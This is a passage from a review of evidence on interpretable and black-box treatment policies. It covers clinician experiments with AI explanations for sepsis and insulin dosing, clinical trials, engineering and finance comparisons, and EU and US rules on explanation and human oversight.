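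Participants did notice a fault in the formulation from the doses it produced. The policy's dose bands followed the distribution of past doses, so the third of its five fluid levels was only 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Other objections were less clearly justified. Eight participants expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which start with fluids, and some dismissed early vasopressors as nonsensical. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so these clinicians may have rejected good advice.

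Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising the legs to test whether more fluid would help. The AI doesn't have the result of such a test. A doctor can know this without an explanation, but a readable policy would also show how heavily the dose depends on readings that the doctor might discount after the test.

### The same advice with and without reasons

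Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, isolated the effect of an explanation more cleanly. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each, out of a pool of 24. Each doctor worked under all four conditions, which varied by patient: no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a ranking of the readings behind it.

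The AI recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL per hour from what doctors prescribed without extra information, compared with 85 mL per hour when the recommendation came with an explanation. The average shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

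On average, the explanation did not make the advice more persuasive, but it may still have been useful. It could have led doctors to follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely without changing the average shift. The researchers could not check this because they did not know the right dose for each patient. They also used a simple ranking, and some doctors commented that the variables in it made no physiological sense.

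On average, doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. This weakens the evidence from any study that measures only trust or satisfaction.

Designers may not know what makes doctors trust a model. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, showed 14 doctors different kinds of evidence about a neural network that predicts death from heart failure, and asked 30 machine-learning experts to guess how confident the doctors would be. The experts guessed badly. Doctors gained more confidence from changing a patient's details and watching the predicted risk change than from learning whether the patient had survived, while the experts had expected the opposite. However, seeing the risk change as expected does not show a doctor whether the model is accurate. The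 longest set of evidence produced less confidence than some shorter ones. With so few doctors, these results are only suggestive.

### When the advice is wrong

Antidepressant choice allows a more direct test, because specialists can rate the options for an invented patient. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 short cases each. Five cases came without advice, and the other 12 came with recommendations the researchers had invented, eight right and four wrong. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a clinician's score was the most common of the five ratings for the drug they chose.

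The researchers compared several explanations. One, a placebo, stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Another highlighted four facts from the patient's history, and a third gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians without advice scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with advice.

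| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the scores, which is evidence of over-reliance, the tendency to follow advice that one should have rejected. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with highlighted facts, and this score was significantly below that of unaided clinicians. But it was not significantly below the score for wrong advice with no explanation, so the experiment doesn't establish that the highlighted facts lowered scores further. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored best if it came with rules of thumb. A possible reason is that a doctor can compare a rule with the patient, but the difference is too small to rely on.

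Clinicians also made little use of correct advice. They averaged a score of 0.356, while accepting every recommendation would have given them 0.667. In the formula, c was far above h, so an explanation that simply made these clinicians more compliant would have raised their average score while making them more vulnerable to errors. That gain depended on the share of wrong advice, which the researchers had set. With a large enough share, the same compliance would have lowered the average. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the advice as more useful.

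In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without explanations, which were marked areas on medical images. An ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and they found that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

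The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations had made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. That clinicians could still be fooled is a serious problem for the argument from a doubtful model, which assumes that a person who sees a bad reason will recognise it. A busy doctor might miss even a seemingly obvious error, such as the lower risk of death that the model in the earlier example gave asthma patients.

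However, a marked area on an image is harder to interpret than a written rule. It shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but the clinician has to work out how. A rule such as "if the patient is over 80, raise the probability of disease" would make the bias explicit, though the experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would have rejected it.

Some experiments leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the benefit in its title, but its participants saw only correct advice, so any explanation that persuaded them to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

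### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Specialists disagree about the best dose for a septic patient, but they can agree that some doses are dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on that agreement. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they prescribed doses for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

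Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a second opinion. Nagendran and colleagues had cited a much worse result for general practitioners, only 10% of whom disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The difference is probably due in part to how obvious the errors were. Festor and colleagues made the unsafe doses extreme and acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped.

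Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe. Out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones, but also 29% of the safe ones (284 of 980), so about 94% of what they stopped would be safe. If the policy's improvements are among the recommendations that look unfamiliar, patients would lose many of them. Explanations could therefore help by reassuring doctors about unusual but sound advice, as well as by warning them about errors.

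This experiment can't show whether explanations did either, because every doctor saw them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, mainly because they looked more at the recommendation itself. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, but the sample was too small to show whether this difference was real. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after an unsafe recommendation.

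The doctors may not have needed the explanations. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could see that a recommendation was very different from their own without knowing why. Explanations would matter more for a moderately wrong dose, which this experiment did not include. The researchers had also invented both the doses and the reasons, as Jacobs and colleagues had, so there was no real policy whose workings the doctors could have learned from the reasons.

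Colleagues also influenced the outcome. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Two junior doctors gave in when the nurse, following a script, tried to talk them out of stopping unsafe advice. A hospital might therefore protect patients more by making sure a senior doctor is available than by adding another chart to the screen.

### Explanations that fit what doctors expect

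Developers can respond to implausible explanations by making them more plausible. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a neural network that recommends insulin doses. A separate method estimates how much each reading, and each pair of readings, contributed to a dose. Three specialists reviewed these estimates, and the developers turned their objections into mathematical constraints on the explanation method. The developers repeated this until the specialists agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense.

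The constraints change the explanation without changing how the network chooses the dose. If the network relied on something absurd, a constraint could remove it from the explanation while it still affected the recommendation, and a doctor would lose a sign that might have revealed the error. The specialists' ratings cannot detect this, because the specialists compared the explanations with medical knowledge, not with the network's calculations.

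He and colleagues also tested how clinicians worked with the system. With its help, junior clinicians chose insulin doses significantly more accurately. Senior clinicians' accuracy changed little, but both groups became more confident. The system supplies a dose as well as reasons, so the junior clinicians could have improved from seeing the dose alone.

These two contributions differed in size in a brain-imaging experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* In the experiment, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an added map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed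 (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### Written reasons and a tree to read by hand

A language model can turn a policy's output into fluent sentences, which may or may not reflect what determined the action. In an example that readers can check, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026, *ReShap*) distilled a neural network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree and had a language model describe one of the tree's choices. The tree chose action 7 because feature 13 was above 0.81, feature 7 was below 1.97 and feature 11 was below 20.08.

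The written account repeats these comparisons correctly, but its claim that the player had identified a "high-certainty scenario" doesn't follow. The language model based that claim on the network having chosen action 7 in about 99.7% of the recorded states at that endpoint of the tree. The percentage measures how consistently the network acted, not how good the action was. A doctor who read a similar sentence about a drug could easily mistake it for a statement about the patient's chances.

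Here the tree lets a reader separate the accurate part of the text from the rest. When a language model recommends a treatment and writes its own reasons, the reader has no such record to compare them with. The reasons may be medically correct yet unrelated to how the model reached the recommendation, so checking them against a textbook isn't enough. One partial test is to change a fact given as decisive and see whether the recommendation changes. Festor and colleagues also warn that language models can present invented content as confidently as sound advice, much like the unsafe recommendations in their simulation.

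Qian and colleagues also tested whether people can work through a tree. They gave 50 participants four game situations, asked which action the tree would take in each, and recorded their answers, response times and trust. This test is closer to Lipton's idea of simulatability than a rating is, because participants have to apply the tree to predict its action. The clinicians who gave the trees of Pace and colleagues high marks for being understandable were reporting an impression.

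The published questions do not fit the published tree. The tree's first test uses feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader cannot take the first step. The printed tree is also limited to three levels to keep it legible, while the one whose game scores the paper reports is larger. The features are numbers produced by a neural network and have no stated meaning. Correct answers would show that people can compare numbers with thresholds, which a doctor also has to do with a treatment tree. But a doctor who reads "lactate above 4" can also ask whether the rule makes medical sense, and the game cannot test whether people can judge a rule in this way.

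### One decision at a time

Most of the clinical experiments added explanations either to a black box, a practice Rudin objects to, or to advice the researchers invented. In the sepsis experiments, clinicians also made only one decision per patient. Festor and colleagues explain that several decisions would have created many more possible scenarios, leaving fewer similar situations to compare.

Doctors get feedback when they treat real patients. One participant in Sivaraman and colleagues' study described giving fluid and checking after an hour or two whether it had worked. Such checks could expose a bad policy even if nobody understood it, but they could also lead doctors to abandon a good policy too early if its benefits take days to appear.

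Doctors' departures from the policy also accumulate over a course of treatment, so a hospital would need to know how patients fare when doctors use the policy selectively. Neither the policy's estimated value nor a single decision can show this.

An interpretable policy might have effects that appear only with time. A doctor who has used a small decision tree for several weeks could learn to anticipate its doses and notice when a patient falls outside the cases it was made for. The same doctor might also get used to the tree and stop checking it. An hour-long experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

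The experiments also tested only one kind of reader, a clinician deciding about a particular patient. The arguments from a doubtful model and an arbitrary formulation apply at least as much to specialists who review a policy before a hospital adopts it. These reviewers could spend days on a tree with 16 endpoints, discussing each branch and looking up the records behind it. Clinicians' failure to spot a biased model in a short case description is a warning, but it doesn't show that such a review would fail too. The experiments don't refute the argument from human understanding either, because a family may be owed an explanation even if explanations don't improve doctors' decisions.

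To test the effect of readability alone, researchers could plant faults in a small treatment tree and show its recommended doses to three groups of doctors. One group would see only the dose, another the dose with a post-hoc explanation, and the third the dose with the tree. The doctors would treat simulated patients whose condition responded to each dose over several days. Because the recommended dose for a given patient state would be the same in all groups, differences in the patients' outcomes would reflect what the doctors could see.

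Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose doctors who see only the dose stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, and doctors who also see the tree stop 92%. Researchers would need about 210 unsafe recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. The simulated ward produced 76 unsafe recommendations in total.

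## Trials and working systems: policies in use in medicine, finance and engineering

Trials on real patients can show what happens when doctors follow a policy for days. If the patients do well, a hospital might reasonably trust a policy that nobody there understands. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for this by exempting systems that have been thoroughly validated in real use from the need for interpretability. Insulin dosing is closer to that level of validation than sepsis treatment, because hospitals in Shanghai have let a learned policy set doses for patients.

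### A learned insulin policy on the ward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. They trained one neural network, the patient model, to predict how a patient's blood glucose would respond to insulin, then used its predictions to train a second network, the policy. The policy received a reward between −1 and 1 for each glucose reading, with −1 for any reading that was too low. Training also penalised doses that differed from what doctors had given, which keeps the policy within the range of normal practice.

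On patients from the external test set, the patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.28 mmol/L. That is slightly more than the width of the doctors' target range before meals, 5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L.

The researchers first compared the policy with doctors on paper. Three specialists agreed on doses for 40 patients. The policy's doses differed from theirs by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years of experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. On cases from another hospital, specialists who didn't know which plan was which preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Both tests measure agreement with expert opinion, which the policy was partly trained to imitate.

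Doctors at the bedside reviewed 40 of the policy's plans and adopted 77.5% of them after at least two weeks of working with the system, more than at the start. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. That trust probably came from watching the doses and their effects, since two weeks on a ward would teach doctors little about how the networks arrive at a dose.

In the trial, the policy recommended insulin doses for 16 inpatients for up to five days. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

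The trial had no control group, and patients who enter hospital to get their glucose under control usually improve. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed from earlier patients and published studies that adjustments by clinicians would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. Under the policy, it fell by exactly that amount. The trial shows that the system can work on a ward, but gives no reason to prefer it to adjustments by clinicians.

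### A randomised comparison with senior doctors

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, report a randomised trial of what appears to be a version of the same system. The two teams share several members. The paper presents the small trial as earlier work, but according to the published dates, the randomised trial began about nine months before the small one.

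The researchers randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to treatment by the system or by senior doctors with more than ten years of experience. Over five days, the system's patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for the doctors' patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 percentage points worse for the system to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to call the system noninferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the interval excluded a deficit of six points or more. The result met that criterion, but the trial doesn't show that the system is better than the senior doctors.

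A system that only matched these doctors would still be valuable, because many hospitals have few specialists. A trial in such a hospital would have to compare the system with the hospital's own doctors, who would also supervise it.

Doctors reviewed all 760 recommendations and adopted 752. The trial therefore tested the system under supervision, though the supervision changed only eight doses or dosing plans. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Doctors may have accepted more of the insulin policy's recommendations because its training kept it close to normal doses. They may also have got used to approving whatever the system recommended. With so few rejections, the trial can't show whether they would have caught a dangerous dose.

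### What 75 patients can rule out

No patient in either group of the randomised trial had severe hypoglycaemia. If the true risk per patient is p, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 75 patients in the system's group, this chance is 5% when p is about 3.9%, so the trial is compatible with a risk of nearly one in 25. To rule out a risk above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 patients without a case.

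A dangerous fault may also affect only one kind of patient. If a condition occurs in one patient in 1,000, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of the 75 patients has it. Ying and colleagues also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery. These exclusions are sensible in a first randomised trial, but they meant that a diabetic patient with sepsis could not take part.

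A doctor could use a small decision tree to look up the doses for patients with failing kidneys. With a neural network, the doctor could instead enter the details of an invented patient, but would have to think of which cases to test.

The average result may not carry over to other settings either. The patients ate standard meals at regular times, but people at home skip meals and go for walks. Nearly all the patients whose records Wang and colleagues used were Han Chinese. Even in the same hospital, a new diabetes drug could change how much insulin patients need. A hospital that relies on trial results alone would then need to repeat at least part of the testing. Doctors who can read the policy may be able to tell which of its rules the new drug affects.

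### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. Many people with type 1 diabetes use these devices every day, and no doctor approves each dose.

The approved insulin-dosing devices mostly run conventional control rules. Some use a form of PID control, the standard method in refineries and paper mills. Others use model predictive control. The algorithm uses a small mathematical model of how insulin and food affect glucose to simulate the next few hours under different dosing plans. It carries out the first step of the best plan, takes a new reading and starts again. A patient couldn't do this calculation by hand, but engineers can inspect the model, whose parameters have a medical meaning, such as how strongly one unit of insulin lowers glucose.

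These rules operate within safety limits. The insulin pump has a maximum rate, and it reduces or stops delivery when glucose is low or approaching a low level. If the sensor fails, the device returns to a preset rate. With most systems, the user also has to announce meals.

Randomised trials have found that people with diabetes keep their blood glucose in the target range for more of the time with automated insulin pumps than with pumps they adjust themselves. But one algorithm's success is weak evidence that another will work. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers randomised trials of systems that range from dosing advice to pumps that use neural networks, and it warns against treating "AI-assisted" systems as a single technology.

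Good outcomes can earn trust in insulin pumps relatively quickly because feedback is fast. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so a badly tuned pump becomes noticeable within hours, and the user can often correct low glucose by eating sugar. In sepsis, by contrast, a doctor who sees a patient die can't tell whether a different dose would have saved them.

### Vasopressin: 227 hospitals but no patients treated

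The most prominent recent sepsis policy has been tested only on patients' records, though on far more of them than the insulin system was. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when norepinephrine (noradrenaline) doesn't raise blood pressure enough. Each hour, the policy decides whether to start the drug, but it doesn't set the dose or decide when to stop.

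The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five hospitals in California, then applied it to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. The doctors had not seen the policy's advice, but when their actions matched it, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

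External validation means testing a policy on data from places that weren't used to build it. It can expose a policy that has adapted to the peculiarities of one hospital's records. It offers much less protection against hidden confounding, because doctors in Boston and Pittsburgh may delay vasopressin for the same unrecorded reasons as doctors in California. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data omitted the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. By the study's calculation, an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of following the policy and the chance of death by somewhat under 50% could explain the whole result.

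External validation also shows how much practice differs between hospitals. The table gives the median norepinephrine dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, at which vasopressin was started or would have been started.

| Records | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 208 hospitals across the United States | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania | 0.60 | 0.20 |

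The policy would have started vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than the doctors did in all three sets of records. But the Californian doctors whose decisions it learned from had started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of only 0.14, so part of its advice to start early may be a Californian habit applied to other hospitals. That habit can't fully explain the advice, because the Californian doctors gave vasopressin to only a quarter of their patients. Still, it might not suit the patients in Pennsylvania, who were receiving about three times as much norepinephrine at the onset of shock as those in California.

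Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one point when the norepinephrine dose fell. With only these two parts counted and no discounting, a patient whose dose fell in 25 separate hours before death would end with a positive total. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave all parts of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps.

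The study compared the policy with simple rules that a doctor could remember, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. All did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug much later than current guidelines and evidence suggest, and that a threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer test. The study therefore doesn't show how much performance a hospital would lose by choosing a readable rule.

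Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are another reason for caution. Together, they suggest a 5% lower risk of death, but the confidence interval includes no effect. These trials didn't test the learned policy's timing, so they can't refute it. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

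A randomised trial of the policy would have to be large. About 40% of the patients in the external records died. If following the policy reduced the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 35%, and researchers would need around 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If mortality fell only to 38%, as the earlier trials would suggest, researchers would need more than 9,000 in each group.

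### Testing the simple version

Researchers are already testing a simpler form of the same idea. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial describes two strategies for when to start vasopressin. Doctors start it when the combined dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, depending on the strategy. Each hospital follows one strategy for a period and then switches to the other, but doctors can depart from the assigned strategy when they think a patient needs something else. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, the trial has 2,050 participants, and data collection for its main outcome was due to end on 31 July 2026.

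The trial can test whether doctors should start vasopressin earlier, but not the learned policy, which also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals can adopt it without a neural network. If the thresholds are equally good on average, the policy might still correctly identify which patients need the drug early, but only a trial of the policy itself could show that.

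A threshold is also easier to test. Every doctor can remember it, and researchers can check from the chart whether they followed it. If a trial of the threshold fails, doctors know which idea was wrong, whereas a failed trial of a complex policy would leave open whether the fault lay in the drug's timing, the reward, the training data or the way doctors used the advice.

### Readable code and a trading loss

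A readable policy can still fail disastrously in use. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its order-routing software was conventional code, not a learned policy. The firm had installed a new version on all but one of its servers, and on that server a disused function started sending unwanted orders to the market.

Programmers could read both the old code and the new, but reading the new version would not have revealed the fault, which was that one machine wasn't running it. A simple shield, such as an automatic limit on the total value of orders, could have contained the loss whatever the cause. Readable code helps people find faults in the rule, but a firm also needs to check which rule is running and be able to stop it.

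Finance also shows why a good record can be weak evidence. A trading policy might gain 0.05% on a normal day but have a one in 1,000 chance each day of losing 60%. It would lose money on average, yet it would have a 78% chance of getting through its first year of 250 trading days without such a loss, and a 47% chance of getting through its first three years. An investor who saw only the returns from those years would have no reason to distrust the policy, but someone who could read it might notice that it makes small, steady profits by taking on a rare, large risk.

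Markets can also change because of the policy. If many firms trade by similar rules, their combined orders move prices, and past returns become a poor guide to future ones. A hospital faces a milder form of this problem when doctors come to rely on a system and examine patients less closely than they did during the trial.

### Why car makers keep look-up tables

Engineers can test a controller far more often than doctors can test a treatment, but in regulated industries they still often prefer simple controllers. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research institute Fraunhofer Austria, the car-parts maker Bosch and others, explains why few learned controllers for engines and gearboxes have gone beyond the prototype stage. ISO 26262, the international standard for car software, makes no provision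 for machine learning. Manufacturers therefore keep using look-up tables, which engineers adjust by hand. The tables take a long time to tune, but they are transparent, need very little computing power and fit the approval process.

The researchers looked for a way to use reinforcement learning without putting a neural network in the car. Their example is an automatic gearbox. Every half second, the policy chooses a gear based on the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The reward penalises fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed. They first train a neural network, then distil it into a decision tree of limited size and convert the tree into a look-up table.

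They had first tried to learn a table directly. Each entry had to be learned separately, which took more data, and they had to divide the inputs into ranges by hand. The table also had no sensible values for situations that hadn't come up during training. The neural network is therefore useful during development even though it never goes into the car, much like the networks used to produce the small sepsis trees of Lan and colleagues.

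The table has to stay small. If the tree used ten thresholds for each of the three inputs, a table covering every combination would have 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 entries. An engineer can look up any entry and correct it without affecting the others, but reading them all would be tedious. With 47 inputs, as in the sepsis benchmark, a full table would be impossible.

Laflamme and colleagues trained the policy on one standard driving cycle and planned tests on seven others, which serve a similar purpose to external validation in medicine. They judge a policy by its fuel economy and by how often the car strays too far from the prescribed speed, rather than by the training reward. They use a simulator that resembles the models engineers use in practice, but finding out whether drivers would like the gear changes would require tests in a real car.

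Google has used neural networks to control the cooling of some of its data centres. The system predicts how different settings will affect energy use and temperature, and chooses among those that meet its safety constraints. The local control system checks the chosen settings again before applying them, and operators can return to conventional control at any time.

Good results can justify more trust in a learned system that cools a building than in one that chooses doses in intensive care. Engineers can repeatedly switch the learned controls on and off in the same building and compare electricity use in similar weather. If something goes wrong, the building warms slowly enough for the conventional controls to take over. A hospital can't treat the same septic patient twice to compare two policies, and by the time the effects of a wrong dose appear, returning to the old protocol may not undo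 the harm.

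## Law and ethics: what must be explained to patients and regulators

A patient given a wrong dose, or the family if the patient dies, may want to know who chose the dose and why. Maes and colleagues thought that such ethical and political issues could require decisions to be made in a way humans understand. Lawmakers have turned some of these expectations into duties, but the demands differ, and a black box may meet some but not others. A patient may ask for the reasons behind one dose, while a regulator wants documentation of the whole system. Doctors need the power to overrule the system, and people who think a decision has wronged them need a way to contest it.

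### Reasons for one decision

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, the right concerns decisions based mainly on the system's output.

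Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that assesses creditworthiness or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Software that recommends vasopressor doses would normally count as a medical device, and National Law Review places medical devices in a separate group of high-risk systems, those embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. A patient could therefore probably use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a learned system's triage decision, but not of the dose it set.

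The article doesn't specify how much detail a person should get. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice addressed that question for a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on case C-203/22, summarises the dispute. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The court ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, but merely handing over the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

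A black box can supply the comparison the court suggests. For a policy with 48 inputs, trying ten other values for each input takes 480 runs. Changing two inputs at once takes another 112,800, which is still quick for most networks. If the search finds that the policy would have withheld a vasopressor at a blood pressure of 68, that finding is true of the policy because it comes from running it. A ranking produced by a second model, like the random forests that Komorowski and colleagues used, is less reliable because it may not reflect the principles "actually applied".

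But a single comparison leaves a lot out, and the company chooses which one to give. A customer who hears that €200 more income would have changed the result doesn't learn whether the score also penalises her postcode. In a small decision tree, her path would show every test that led to the refusal. But even an interpretable policy can be explained badly. A tree with 1,000 endpoints is an algorithm too, and a company that sent it to a customer without marking her path would probably fall short of what the ruling requires.

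The GDPR right also applies only if there is an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) recounts. This could matter in hospitals. In the randomised insulin trial, doctors adopted nearly every recommendation, and a patient's lawyer could ask whether they were still making the decisions. The more routinely doctors approve a policy's recommendations, the stronger a patient's claim to an explanation of the policy itself.

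### Documentation of the whole system

A hospital that buys a treatment policy needs to know how it performs across many patients. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The developer must give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. Information that helps to explain the output is required only "where applicable".

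artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* traces these duties to concerns about the "opacity and complexity of certain AI systems". Lawmakers responded by demanding information about opaque systems, not by banning them. A neural network with thorough test results and clearly stated limits could probably comply. Documentation can also tell a hospital things that nobody could learn by reading the policy, such as which hospitals the training data came from and how the policy performed on patients with failing kidneys.

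The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, giving developers more time to prepare. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to a sepsis dosing device. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13, but it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027 either.

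American bank regulators take a looser approach. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011. The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes how banks can validate a model by examining its design, assumptions and data, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. It adds that for some models, evaluating the underlying theory may be less practical than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore validate a black box partly by comparing it with other models, without anyone following its calculations.

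The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, so a simple model may need less scrutiny. It also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. These experts can question a network's training data and test results without understanding its calculations, but if they can read a model, they can question its calculations too.

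The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, but excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Conventional order-routing code like Knight Capital's would therefore probably not count as a model, and a bank that checked only its models would miss that kind of failure.

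The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explanations by who needs them. Its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need information about how the system works and what it did, while a pilot needs an explanation that is usable in the time available. The agency also asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system will perform well enough on new inputs. Developers can provide much of this evidence for a neural network through testing and formal verification.

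### The power to overrule

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Developers can give doctors these powers over any black box, since a doctor doesn't have to understand a network to order a different dose.

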